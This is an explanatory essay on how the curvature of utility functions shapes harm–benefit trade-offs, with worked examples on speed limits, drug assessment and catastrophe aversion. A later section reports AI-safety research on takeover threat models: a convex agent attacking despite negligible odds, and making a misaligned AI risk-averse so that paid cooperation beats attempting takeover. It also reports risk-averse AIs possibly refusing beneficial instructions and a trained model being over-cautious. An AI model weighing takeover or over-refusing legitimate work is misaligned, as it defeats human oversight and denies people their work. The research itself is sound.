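# How the curvature of utility functions sets trade-offs between harm and benefit in machine decisions

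## What a utility curve is and what its bend means

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of a decision, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists and decision analysts use utility functions to describe or advise people who choose under uncertainty, and engineers use them to build programs that choose on their own. When outcomes differ in several respects, the usual method is to convert each respect into its own number and add the numbers. The conversion need not be proportional. Ten injuries may count as ten times as bad as one, or more, or less, and whoever writes the function has to choose which.

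Take a program that sets speed limits for a city. For each possible set of limits it has two forecasts: b, the travel time saved in a year (in thousands of hours), and h, the number of people injured. Both run from 0 to 100. Decision analysts call a measured quantity of this kind an attribute. The program scores an option as

score = w_b · u(b) − w_h · d(h)

The per-attribute curve u turns time saved into utility. The curve d turns injuries into disutility, a positive number that the program subtracts. Both curves run from 0 to 1, so the weight w_b is how much the score rises when time saved goes from its worst level to its best, and w_h is how much it falls when injuries go from none to 100. In the worked examples, both curves are power functions: u(b) = (b/100)^α and d(h) = (h/100)^β.

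Changing only the exponents can reverse a decision. For example, a fast option is forecast to save 64 thousand hours and cause 36 injuries, and a slow one to save 36 thousand hours and cause 16 injuries. Time has a weight of 0.4 and injuries 0.6. If both curves are straight (α = β = 1), the slow option scores higher, 0.048 to 0.040. If α is 0.5 and β is 2, the fast option scores higher, 0.242 to 0.225.

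Real forecasts are uncertain. The standard treatment is expected utility: score every outcome that an option might have, multiply each score by its probability, and add. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expectation of some utility function. The theorem leaves the shape of that function open. (It does not require the attributes to add up, either; adding is one combining rule among several.)

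### Three shapes, and the sign of harm

A rising utility curve is concave if each further unit adds less utility than the one before, linear if each adds the same amount, and convex if each adds more. With α = 0.5 the curve is concave, and the first 50 thousand hours add 0.71 to utility while the next 50 thousand add 0.29. With α = 1 it is linear, and each 50 thousand hours adds 0.5. With α = 2 it is convex, and the first 50 thousand hours add 0.25 while the next 50 thousand add 0.75.

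When a program ranks options by expected utility, the same shapes also determine how it treats gambles. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an option saves 100 thousand hours or nothing. The option's average is 50 thousand hours and its expected utility is 0.5. With α = 0.5, a certain 25 thousand hours also has a utility of 0.5, so the program ranks the two equally, even though the certain amount is only half the gamble's average. That amount is the gamble's certainty equivalent. A program is risk-averse if it ranks a gamble below getting the gamble's average for certain, and risk-seeking if it ranks the gamble higher.

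Harm invites a mistake here, because the score contains d with a minus sign in front. If disutility steepens, so that the second 50 injuries are worse than the first 50, then d is convex. But utility as a function of injuries is −d, and turning a convex curve upside down makes it concave. Steepening disutility therefore means risk aversion about harm. Flattening disutility means risk seeking. An exponent above 1 has opposite meanings on the two sides of the score:

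| Curve | As written | Utility as a function of the attribute | Attitude to risk | Sure amount equal to a coin toss between 0 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit, α = 0.5 | utility flattens | concave | risk-averse | 25 |
| Benefit, α = 1 | utility is straight | linear | risk-neutral | 50 |
| Benefit, α = 2 | utility steepens | convex | risk-seeking | 71 |
| Harm, β = 0.5 | disutility flattens | convex | risk-seeking | 25 |
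| Harm, β = 1 | disutility is straight | linear | risk-neutral | 50 |
| Harm, β = 2 | disutility steepens | concave | risk-averse | 71 |

In the bottom row, a program with β = 2 would accept up to 71 certain injuries to avoid a 50% chance of 100, although the gamble injures only 50 people on average. Risk aversion about harm protects against the worst case by accepting more injuries on average.

### Measuring the bend, and the usual families

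The second derivative u″ shows which way a curve bends, but it is a poor measure of how much. Double every utility and u″ doubles too, while no decision changes. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, worked with a measure that avoids this, and Kenneth Arrow arrived at it independently. The Arrow–Pratt measure divides by the slope:

A(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x)

The coefficient of absolute risk aversion, A(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x), is positive where a rising utility curve u is concave and negative where it is convex. For a small gamble around x, the average minus the certainty equivalent, measured in the attribute's own units, is about half the variance times A(x). With α = 0.5 and b = 50, A is 0.01, so a coin toss between 40 and 60 (variance 100) should have a certainty equivalent about 0.5 below its average of 50. The exact calculation also gives 49.5, to one decimal place.

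The formula's sign flips for harm, because −d falls as injuries rise. The measure of risk aversion about harm is therefore d″(h)/d′(h), which equals (β − 1)/h for the power curve.

Most applied work draws on a few families of curves:

| Family | Formula | Arrow–Pratt measure |
|---|---|---|
| Power | x^r if r > 0; −x^r if r < 0 | (1 − r)/x |
| Logarithmic | ln x | 1/x |
| Exponential | (1 − e^(−ax))/a, with a ≠ 0 | a |
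| Prospect theory | x^0.88 for gains; −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses | 0.12/x for gains; −0.12/\|x\| for losses |

Wakker (2008), in *Explaining the Characteristics of the Power (CRRA) Utility Family*, showed that the logarithm is the member of the power family at r = 0, and that the curves with negative r are more concave still. Researchers who forget the negative powers can misread their data. In his example, a person considers three gambles that each give either 50 or 10 more years of life. The chances of 50 years are 75, 50 and 25 per cent, and the person values the gambles as equal to 29, 19 and 13.5 years for certain. No positive power fits these values with a sum of squared errors below 33, while an exponential curve gets it down to 1.16. An analyst who tried only these might conclude that the power family is wrong for this person, but the power r = −0.52 reduces the sum to 0.01.

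Power curves have a constant value of x · A(x), which economists call relative risk aversion. Multiplying all outcomes by the same factor therefore doesn't change which option they favor, but moving the zero point can matter a great deal. Wakker compared a coin toss between $200 and $400 with the same toss on top of $100,000 of wealth. An exponent of 0.94 puts the certainty equivalent $1 below the expected value in the first case, while the second requires an exponent of −19 for the same $1 reduction. An exponent is therefore close to meaningless without the range of outcomes it came from. The logarithm and the negative powers also go to minus infinity as x approaches zero, which is awkward for harms because the most common outcome is often no injuries. Wakker's pragmatic fix is to add a small constant to x before applying the curve.

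Prospect theory is a psychological account of how people actually choose, and its curve measures gains and losses from a reference point, usually the present situation. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, described the curve as typically concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, explained both bends with one principle, that a change matters less the farther it is from the reference point. The numbers in the table are the values commonly quoted from their work, and they are the defaults in Homo Deus Lab's online simulator, *Prospect Theory Calculator*. With these numbers, a gain of 100 has a value of about 58 and a loss of 100 has a value of about −129.

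The textbook section *Prospect Theory* in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates the effect of the reference point with an example. Anthony owns $1 million and Betty owns $4 million. Each can choose to end up with $2 million for certain or take an even chance of ending up with $1 million or $4 million. If they have the same utility curve over final wealth, they make the same choice. Prospect theory predicts that Anthony will take the sure $2 million because he can only gain, and that Betty will gamble because she can only lose.

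The loss side of this curve has an exponent β of 0.88, which implies mild risk seeking about harm. Copying it into a program that maximises expected utility would be a mistake, even for a designer who wants the program to choose as people do. Prospect theory combines the curve with probability weighting, because people treat stated probabilities as larger or smaller than they are, and small ones often as larger. Tversky and Kahneman found risk seeking for losses of high probability but risk aversion for losses of low probability. A program that copied the curve but used the stated probabilities would gamble on rare disasters, where people tend to be cautious. The textbook also warns more generally that a theory that predicts human choices better is not necessarily the best one for an artificial agent.

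### Why the unit of measurement matters

Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, changes no decision because the expected scores stay in the same order. The zero and unit of utility are therefore arbitrary, as they are for everyday temperature scales. But the multiplication has to apply to the whole score. Doubling d(h) without halving w_h makes every injury count twice as much against time saved.

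If the utility curve is a power function, a proportional change in the attribute's unit is harmless. Counting time in minutes instead of hours, for example, multiplies every utility of time by the same factor, and adjusting the weight offsets this. An exponential curve also needs a new value of a. A nonlinear change of unit changes how the curve bends.

For example, sound pressure in pascals and sound level in decibels describe the same noise. The level is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the pressure divided by a reference pressure of 20 micropascals. Suppose the speed-limit program also counts traffic noise, with disutility proportional to pressure, and faces an even chance of 40 or 80 decibels outside someone's window. Those levels correspond to pressures of 0.002 and 0.2 pascals, which average 0.101 pascals, or 74 decibels. The program is therefore indifferent between the gamble and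 a certain 74 decibels. Two analysts can look at these same choices and describe them differently. One plots disutility against pressure, sees a straight line, and calls the program risk-neutral. The other plots it against decibels, sees an average of 60 and a sure equivalent of 74, and reports marked risk aversion.

The second plot is an exponential curve, as expected from Wakker's algebra, because the exponential family is the power family with e^x in place of x. Logarithmic scales also have a basis in perception. Weber's law holds that the smallest change a person notices in a stimulus is a fixed proportion of that stimulus. *Psychophysical Laws in Risk Theory* (Sinn, 1985) uses this law to derive constant relative risk aversion, and therefore the power family, for a short-sighted maximiser of expected utility.

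### Diminishing value and attitude to risk

Curvature depends on the unit, which raises the question of whether any unit is the right one. Most goods with a market price have been measured in money. Pain and health have no natural scale like this, and Aumann (2016), in *A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion*, proposed measuring them by how the agent values outcomes that are certain. A utility curve may then bend because further units are worth less to the agent even without uncertainty, because the agent dislikes uncertainty itself, or both.

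Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, used an example about oranges to separate attitude to risk from the declining worth of additional goods. A person is indifferent between three oranges for certain and a coin toss between eight and none. The toss yields four on average, so by the usual definition the person is risk-averse. But suppose that going from none to three oranges is worth exactly as much to this person as going from three to eight. Then the declining worth of oranges fully explains the indifference, without any further aversion to risk. Dyer and Sarin call such a person relatively risk-neutral, a different idea from economists' relative risk aversion despite the similar name.

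In their scheme utility is a function of a function:

u(x) = f(v(x))

The inner function v gives the strength of preference for sure amounts, and the outer function f adds the attitude to risk. Differentiating twice splits the Arrow–Pratt measure accordingly:

A_u(x) = A_v(x) + v′(x) · A_f(v(x))

A_v is the bend from diminishing value, and the remainder comes from risk attitude. The two can cancel. If v is the square root of x and f squares its input, then u(x) = x. This person's choices between gambles look indifferent to risk, although each further unit is worth less to them and they seek risk when outcomes are measured by v. The decibel example follows the same equation, with the decibel-to-pressure conversion in place of v. Dyer and Sarin also suggested, as a hypothesis to test, that the S-shape in prospect theory comes from v and that people's attitude to risk is the same on both sides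 of the reference point.

Economists have disputed for decades whether the split means anything. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli attributed risk aversion to the declining worth of extra money. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage treated the utility function only as a record of choices among gambles. Dyer and Sarin concede that strength of preference rests on introspection and that no observed choice can verify it directly. In *What's in a u?*, Alaoui and Penta (2025) try to get around this problem by imagining a second good that serves purely as a yardstick. Its worth adds to the worth of money, and having more of it never changes which money gambles a person accepts. The amount of this good that a person would trade for each sum of money then gives v without any gambles. They prove that under these conditions f must be either linear or exponential, so a single number captures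 the pure attitude to risk. Real goods will satisfy the conditions approximately at best, but the proof establishes that expected utility theory has room for both sources of bend, which many economists had denied.

Under this split, the speed-limit program is exactly risk-neutral in Aumann's sense, whatever α and β are. Aumann, building on earlier work, defines risk aversion as a preference for hedging. Suppose one coin toss decides between "much time saved, many injuries" and "little time saved, few injuries", and another decides between the best of both and the worst of both. A risk-averse agent prefers the first toss, which is hedged. A program that adds its attributes gives the two tosses the same expected score, because each good level and each bad level has a probability of one half in both. The program accepts 71 certain injuries under β = 2 only because it counts the second 50 injuries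 as three times as bad as the first 50. In the sign table, "risk-averse" has its ordinary sense, measured against the number of injuries.

A designer who wants caution beyond that has to add it outside the sum, by applying a concave f to the whole score. If the designer copies a curve from a person's choices among gambles into a program that mostly chooses between outcomes that are certain, that person's attitude to risk will carry over as if it were a judgement about how bad injuries are. When several experts each supply a curve, Dyer and Sarin recommend asking them only for v, and taking f from the group's consensus or from a representative of the organisation making the decision.

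## Working out how much benefit the system demands for each unit of harm

Once a designer has fixed the two curves and the two weights, the speed-limit program has a set rate for how many more hours an option must save to make up for one more injury, whether or not anyone meant to set one. For Keeney and Raiffa, in the textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, the basic question whenever objectives conflict is how much loss on one a person would accept for a fixed gain on the other.

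A few extra injuries, Δh, lower the score by about w_h · d′(h) · Δh. A little extra time saved, Δb, raises it by about w_b · u′(b) · Δb. The score stays the same when these two amounts are equal, which gives the trade-off rate:

Δb/Δh = w_h · d′(h) / (w_b · u′(b))

Economists call this a marginal rate of substitution. Its unit here is thousands of hours per injury, and for the power curves it works out as

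(w_h/w_b) · (β/α) · (h/100)^(β−1) · (b/100)^(1−α)

If both curves are straight, the rate is w_h/w_b at every point. In an additive score, no other pair of curves gives a constant rate. If time saved stays fixed and injuries vary, the rate changes with d′(h), so a constant rate requires a constant d′. By the same argument, with injuries fixed and time saved varying, u′ must also be constant.

Drug assessment offers a real example of the constant rate. *A Comparison of Various Aggregation Functions in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis* (Menzies, Saint-Hilary and Mozgunov, 2021) describes the usual linear score, which gives benefit a weight of w and risk a weight of 1 − w. A treatment with x% more risk than another then needs (1 − w)/w times x% more benefit to score equally. With w = 0.25, a drug needs three more points of benefit to offset each extra point of risk, whether it already helps a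 tenth of patients or nine tenths. Menzies and colleagues consider this constant rate a defect, along with the fact that a drug with almost no benefit can score highest if it is safe enough.

Straight curves also usually give a constant rate only over a limited range. *Including Quantitative Benefit‐Risk Assessment in Seamless Phase 2/3 Designs With Dose Selection*, a paper on choosing drug doses, uses a linear score whose curves are straight between the lowest and highest values the analyst considers plausible and flat outside them. Above the upper limit of a benefit curve, u′ is zero, so further benefit cannot offset any more harm. If the harm curve has the same flat ends, harm beyond its worst plausible level does not lower the score any further.

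### Three options under different curves

Suppose the program has three options and both weights equal 1. Weights of 0.5 would halve every score without changing the ranking. Option A saves 90 thousand hours and injures 55 people, option B saves 50 thousand hours and injures 20, and option C saves 20 thousand hours and injures nobody.

| Curves | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
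| α = 1, β = 1 | 0.350 | 0.300 | 0.200 | A |
| α = 1, β = 2 | 0.598 | 0.460 | 0.200 | A |
| α = 0.5, β = 1 | 0.399 | 0.507 | 0.447 | B |
| α = 0.5, β = 2 | 0.646 | 0.667 | 0.447 | B |
| α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | 0.207 | 0.260 | 0.447 | C |

When the utility functions are linear, the program requires a gain of 1,000 hours for each additional injury. Moving from B to A gains 40,000 hours and adds 35 injuries, or about 1,143 hours per injury, so the program chooses A.

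With α = 0.5 and β = 2, the program chooses B because the utility of time flattens, which shrinks A's advantage in utility over B from 0.40 to 0.24. The steeper disutility curve (β = 2) on its own leaves A ahead by a wider margin than before. Both disutility curves run from 0 to 1, and a convex curve with fixed ends lies below the straight line everywhere in between. A's 55 injuries therefore have a disutility of 0.55 on the straight curve but only about 0.30 on the squared one.

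Steepening the harm curve changes how many more hours the program requires to accept one more injury. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, the trade-off rate is about 0.57 at B, so one more injury there requires about 570 more hours. At A the rate is about 2.09, or 2,090 hours. At C it is zero, because the squared curve starts out flat. The squared curve is as steep as the straight one at exactly 50 injuries, so the program requires more hours per additional injury than a linear program would above that point, and fewer below it. A designer who picks β = 2 out of caution in a city where injuries never exceed 30 therefore makes the program less cautious, unless the weight on injuries also goes up.

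The rate applies only to small changes. Multiplying the 0.57 at B by the 35 extra injuries would imply that A needs to save only about 70 thousand hours to match B. Solving √(b/100) = 0.707 − 0.04 + 0.3025 gives the exact requirement, 94 thousand hours. A saves 90 thousand, so it ranks slightly below B.

With flattening disutility, by contrast, each further injury adds less disutility than the one before. When α = β = 0.5 and the weights are equal, the trade-off rate simplifies to √(b/h), which has no upper limit as h approaches zero. Starting from C, the first injury requires 9.9 thousand more hours, the second 4.7 thousand and the twentieth 2.0 thousand. B would have to save 80 thousand hours to match C, but it saves only 50 thousand. Once an option injures many people, though, a few more injuries add little to its disutility. The hundredth injury adds a twentieth as much as the first,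 whereas under β = 2 it adds 199 times as much.

Because the penalty for an injury depends on how many others are counted with it, the total penalty depends on how much each decision covers. Suppose the program sets limits for twenty districts separately and counts injuries from zero in each. Under β = 2, five injuries in each district carry a penalty of 0.0025 per district, or 0.05 in total. The same 100 injuries carry a penalty of 1 in a single citywide decision. Under β = 0.5, the separate penalties add up to 4.47, while the citywide penalty is still 1. If the function is linear, the separate and citywide totals are equal.

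### A drug comparison that depends on the bend

Menzies and colleagues compared the linear score with several alternatives, including a product score that multiplies a power of the benefit by a power of the safety level (1 minus the risk). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which treatment ranks higher, so this is really an additive score with logarithmic curves. Its trade-off rate is

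(1 − w)/w · benefit / (1 − risk)

With equal weights, the rate is 2.0 at a benefit of 0.9 and a risk of 0.55, and 0.63 at a benefit of 0.5 and a risk of 0.2. These are close to the rates at A and B under α = 0.5 and β = 2. Another alternative, the Scale Loss Score, adds reciprocal powers and curves even more sharply.

They applied the scores to trial data on two antidepressants and a placebo. The benefit was response to treatment, and the harms were nausea, insomnia and anxiety. To make the comparison fair, they chose weights for the product score and the Scale Loss Score so that each score's trade-off rate matched the linear score's as closely as possible at the middle of the range. They recommended one treatment over another if the probability that it had the better score exceeded 80%.

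With a weight of 0.58 on response, fluoxetine had a 66.9% probability of beating the placebo under the linear score, which is too low for a recommendation. The probability was 80.4% under the product score and 81.4% under the Scale Loss Score, both high enough to recommend fluoxetine. With equal weights on all four criteria, the probability was only 7.2% under the linear score, so the placebo was clearly better by that measure. It was 37.0% under the product score and 47.3% under the Scale Loss Score, which is too close for a recommendation either way.

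The difference comes mostly from the low end of the benefit curve. About 37% of placebo patients responded. Menzies and colleagues set the bottom of the response scale at 20% and the top at 80%, which put the placebo at 0.28, with plausible values down to 0.13. Logarithmic curves are very steep in that range. If the scale had started at zero, the placebo would have been at about 0.46 and the penalty would have been milder. The curvature changed the recommendation, and a different choice of endpoint might also change it.

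### A certain harm or a gamble

Disutility that steepens as injuries increase also makes the program risk-averse about injuries, while disutility that flattens makes it risk-seeking. Given a choice between 50 certain injuries and an even chance of none or 100, the program chooses the certain injuries under β = 2, because their disutility is 0.25 and the gamble's expected disutility is 0.5. Under β = 0.5, the certain injuries have a disutility of 0.71 and the gamble's expected disutility is still 0.5, so the program gambles.

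If the utility of time is linear and the weights are equal, the program with β = 2 would give up 25 thousand hours of saved time to have the 50 certain injuries instead of the gamble. The program with β = 0.5 would give up 21 thousand hours to have the gamble. If the odds change, the program with β = 2 gambles only when the chance of 100 injuries is below 25%. The program with β = 0.5 gambles until that chance passes 71%, when the gamble injures 71 people on average.

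An exponent below 1 makes a program require a very large benefit before it injures a first person, but it also makes the program risk mass casualties for some chance of hurting nobody. An exponent above 1 guards against mass casualties but gives the first few injuries almost no weight. A single power curve can't avoid both problems, and which is worse when the harms are deaths is a moral question.

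### Dividing a fixed budget

Curvature also determines whether a program spreads resources or concentrates them. Suppose a city has 100 staff hours a week to divide between road repair, weighted 0.6, and crossing patrols, weighted 0.4, and both services have the same utility curve. If the curve is straight, every hour adds more weighted utility in road repair, so road repair gets all 100 hours.

With square-root utility, the first hours in each service are worth the most. The best split is the one at which the last hour adds the same weighted utility in both, so 0.6/√x₁ = 0.4/√x₂. This gives road repair 69 hours and crossing patrols 31, with a score of 0.72. Giving everything to road repair would score 0.6. For any power below 1 the general rule is

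x₁/x₂ = (0.6/0.4)^(1/(1−α))

| Exponent α | Hours for road repair | Hours for crossing patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (straight) | 100 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 98 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 31 |
| 0 (logarithm) | 60 | 40 |
| −1 | 55 | 45 |

Only the logarithm divides the hours in proportion to the weights. In this problem, a slightly curved utility function, such as one with an exponent of 0.9, gives almost the same result as a straight line, though a designer might expect it to guarantee each service a reasonable share.

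With a convex curve, α = 2, the program specialises again. Spending all 100 hours on road repair scores 0.6, and spending them all on patrols scores 0.4. The equation that gave the best split for the square root now gives the worst one, 40 hours for repair and 60 for patrols, which scores 0.24. A search that starts at 30 hours for repair and makes only small improvements will end with everything in patrols, scoring 0.4 instead of the best possible 0.6.

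Specialising programs are also sensitive to small changes in the weights. If the weights change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, a linear program moves all 100 hours from one service to the other, while a square-root program moves four.

Harm follows the same pattern with the signs reversed. If 100 injuries must fall somewhere in two equally weighted districts, a program with β = 2 puts 50 in each, because the total disutility is then 0.5, compared with 1 if they all fall in one district. With β = 0.5, an even split raises the total to 1.41, so the program puts all 100 in one district.

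### Agents with concave or convex utility in resources

The curves so far have measured outcomes for a city, but writers on AI safety also apply them to the resources an agent controls, such as money or computing power. The online essay *All About Concave and Convex Agents* defines this utility as how good an outcome the agent could reach with a given quantity of resources. One commenter on the essay compared dividing resources between two agents to dividing a budget between two services. The commenter noted that total utility is highest when the resources are shared if the agents are concave, but when one agent gets everything if they are convex.

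Two agents with concave utility functions would each rather take half of a resource than toss a coin for all of it, which makes them easier to share with. Agents with convex utility functions prefer deals that are lotteries, such as the coin toss.

A concave agent and a convex one can still both gain from a trade. In the essay's example, Amicus is concave, Vespasian is convex, and each will have 10 gold if times are bad and 40 if they are good, with even odds. They agree that Vespasian will give Amicus some gold in bad times and get the same amount back in good times. If they transfer 5 gold, and utility is the square root of gold for Amicus and its square for Vespasian, Amicus's expected utility rises from 4.74 to 4.89 and Vespasian's from 850 to 1,025. Both gain because the agreement reduces risk for Amicus, who dislikes it, and increases it for Vespasian, who likes it.

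Extreme convexity is a bigger problem because it makes an agent accept very poor odds. If an agent's utility doubles with each unit of resources, ten more units multiply it by 1,024, so the agent would risk everything it has for a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting them. In the essay's example, such an agent controls the whole world except for one house, whose owner can destroy the universe if attacked. The agent attacks even though its chance of success is one in eighty billion. Commenters pointed out that an agent like this would probably have ruined itself long before it became powerful, because it keeps taking gambles that it almost always loses. They also pointed out that the owner could have offered a lottery for the house at slightly better odds, on condition that the agent shut down if it lost. The agent would accept if each side could trust the other to honour the result.

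Thornley and MacAskill want developers to make AI systems concave on purpose. In *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) they consider an AI that has acquired goals its developers did not intend and sees a 50% chance of successfully taking over the universe. If its utility is linear in resources, only an offer of more than half the universe would make cooperation more attractive. They propose an exponential curve instead:

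u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars. This utility never exceeds 1, so the takeover attempt has an expected utility of at most 0.5. The AI would prefer a promise of about $394, even if it saw only a 51% chance that humans would keep it. With the same level of trust, a linear AI would require 98% of the universe. For a smaller concession, such as performing a task that would lower its chance of takeover from 50% to 49%, the linear AI would require almost 2% of the universe and the exponential one $1.99.

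The ceiling on utility also means that no payment is large enough once the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than humans are to pay. Making the curve bend more sharply doesn't help, and it creates another problem, because a sufficiently risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with 99% probability than earn $394 with 51% probability. There is more room to flatten the curve. With a coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about sums around $1,000, and the necessary offer rises to about $3.94 million, which humans could still afford to pay a very capable system.

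Thornley and MacAskill also acknowledge that concavity can make an AI with good aims less useful. An AI that cares only about human welfare, and is risk-averse about it, might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good because following it would slightly raise the chance of a terrible future. They are less worried that a richer AI will stop working hard. In their view, utility differences reflect only preferences among gambles, so an AI with $1,000 need not put less effort into earning another dollar than an AI with $10.

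Many recent models behave as if their utility were close to linear. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered OpenAI models either a sure number of tokens or an even chance of 20 tokens or none. Among the full-size models, the average certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other leading models they tested, so not all newer models are moving towards linear utility. The experiment did not separate dislike of risk from the diminishing value of each additional token.

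Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to instil Thornley and MacAskill's curve in four Qwen and Gemma models by training them to act on a written description of a risk-averse character. An agent with this curve values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, and its risk aversion becomes extreme with larger sums. One test question gives the AI $70,000 and a choice of two gambles. The first has an 86% chance of gaining $28,000, the second has a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, and both lose the $70,000 otherwise. The second is better by more than $660,000 on average, but an agent with this curve would choose the first, because at this scale almost nothing matters to it except the chance of losing everything.

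In the Gemma models, the trained preference carried over strongly from money to computing hours, and more weakly to lives saved and to a user's money. The larger Gemma model was also over-cautious on every question about a gamble close to the indifference point. So a model can learn to avoid risk without learning the trade-off rate its designers intended.

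## Choosing a shape for harms to people

Suppose the speed-limit program also forecasts deaths. Its designer must decide whether the tenth death in a year adds as much disutility as the first, or more, or less. The choice matters most when options cause the same number of deaths on average but spread the danger differently.

*The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* (Linnerooth-Bayer, 1993) compares four dangers that each kill an average of one person in a group of 1,000. The table gives each danger's expected disutility if k deaths have a disutility of k^β, so one certain death has a disutility of 1.

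| Danger | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person has an independent 1-in-1,000 risk | 0.77 | 1 | 2.0 |
| There is a 1-in-10 chance that everyone has a 1-in-100 risk | 0.31 | 1 | 11.0 |
| There is a 1-in-1,000 chance that everyone dies | 0.03 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Two people each have a 1-in-2 risk and the rest have none | 0.85 | 1 | 1.5 |

If the curve is a straight line, the four dangers are equally bad. A small chance of killing everyone is about 500 times as bad as the independent risks when β = 2, but less than a twentieth as bad when β = 0.5.

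### Arguments for each shape

The argument for a straight line is that every life should count the same, however many other people die. Linnerooth-Bayer quotes the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues, who thought public decision makers were morally obliged to save as many lives as possible. Standard cost-benefit analysis follows this rule. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) explains that it multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed sum, then about $8 million at the US Environmental Protection Agency.

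Economists also defend the straight curve by asking what people in danger would pay to remove the danger. In the first three rows of the table, each person has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, so someone who cares only about surviving would pay the same in each case. Linnerooth-Bayer points out that this assumes people don't care how they die or who controls the danger, and that their friends and relatives would pay nothing to protect them.

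The usual argument for a steepening curve is that a disaster does damage that the same number of deaths would not do if they happened one at a time. Rheinberger and Treich discuss an example by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in which three environmental problems each kill 200 people on average. One kills 200 people for certain, another has even odds of killing 400 or nobody, and the third has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million. Sunstein would address the third problem first, because losing two thirds of the US population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people.

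Some European regulators build a similar preference into their safety limits. They plot the frequency of accidents that kill at least N people against N, on logarithmic scales, and draw a line above which they consider the risk intolerable. If the line has a slope steeper than 1, an accident ten times as deadly must be more than ten times as rare. Rheinberger and Treich object that such limits have little theory behind them.

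Much of the extra damage in a disaster also has little to do with the number of deaths. The US President and Vice President fly separately because the country needs one of them to survive. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that a family of four should fly together if it can choose among four aircraft and knows that one is defective. Each member has a one-in-four risk either way, but flying together leaves almost no chance that some will survive to mourn the others. A machine using a steepening curve over deaths would split up the family, while one using a flattening curve would put the President and Vice President on the same plane.

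The case for a flattening curve comes from fairness; few people argue directly that the hundredth death matters less than the first. *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (Keeney, 1980) considers projects such as power plants, where a small group often bears the danger while other people get the benefits. A designer might reasonably want a program to favor options that spread such risks more evenly. If the program scores only the number of deaths, it can do this only if the disutility of deaths flattens.

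### Keeney's theorem

Keeney proved this in a second article of the same year, *Equity and Public Risk*. The case of two people shows why it is true. Let their chances of dying be p₁ and p₂, independent of each other, and let u(0), u(1) and u(2) be the utilities of no deaths, one death and two. (This u is the −d of the earlier sections, so it falls as deaths rise.) Both people die with probability p₁p₂, exactly one dies with probability p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂, and nobody dies with probability (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The expected utility is

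(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) · u(0) + (p₁ + p₂ − 2p₁p₂) · u(1) + p₁p₂ · u(2)

Collecting the terms that contain p₁p₂ gives

u(0) − (p₁ + p₂) · [u(0) − u(1)] + p₁p₂ · [u(0) − 2u(1) + u(2)]

If the total risk p₁ + p₂ is fixed, only the last term can change. The product p₁p₂ is largest when the two risks are equal. For a total of 20%, it is 0.01 if each person has a 10% risk, 0.0075 if the risks are 15% and 5%, and zero if one person has the whole 20%. A program therefore prefers balanced risks only if the last bracket is positive, which means that

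u(0) + u(2) > 2u(1)

This is the condition for u to be convex. The second death must add less disutility than the first, so the program must be risk-seeking about deaths. If exactly k other people are certain to die, the same argument applies to u(k), u(k + 1) and u(k + 2), so u must be convex everywhere.

Keeney also defined catastrophe aversion as a preference for a larger chance of few deaths over a proportionally smaller chance of many. Given a choice between one certain death and an even chance of two deaths or none, a catastrophe-averse program prefers the certain death, so u(1) must exceed the average of u(0) and u(2). But a program with those utilities also prefers unequal risks across people, so no curve over the number of deaths can produce both catastrophe aversion and a preference for equal risks.

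The conflict arises because both people can die when the risk is balanced between them as two independent risks, but at most one can die when one person bears all of it. The table shows the same effect in a larger group. With β = 2, the program chooses to give two people a 50% chance of death each rather than spread the risk over 1,000 people.

The risks in real disasters are seldom independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) extends the theorem to dependent risks. In the two-person formula, the probability that both people die replaces p₁p₂. Balancing the risks conflicts with catastrophe aversion only if it raises that probability. According to Rheinberger and Treich, the conflict remains as long as moving risk from the more exposed person to the less exposed one does not reduce the correlation between their fates.

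### What people choose when lives are at stake

Two years after Keeney's article, Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, tested which of the two attitudes people hold. They asked 118 people to choose between two dangers to a group of 100. In one, one person, not yet identified, would certainly die and the other 99 would survive. In the other, each of the 100 would have an independent 1% chance of dying. A hundred of the 118 chose the certain death.

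The independent risks have a 37% chance of killing nobody, a 37% chance of killing one person and a 26% chance of killing two or more. Their expected disutility is 1.99 if β = 2 and 0.77 if β = 0.5, compared with 1 for the certain death. Most respondents therefore chose as if each additional death added more disutility than the one before. But we can learn little from this question about their views on fairness. If chance picks the victim, everyone has a 1% risk in both options, so someone who valued equal risk for its own sake would have no reason to prefer either.

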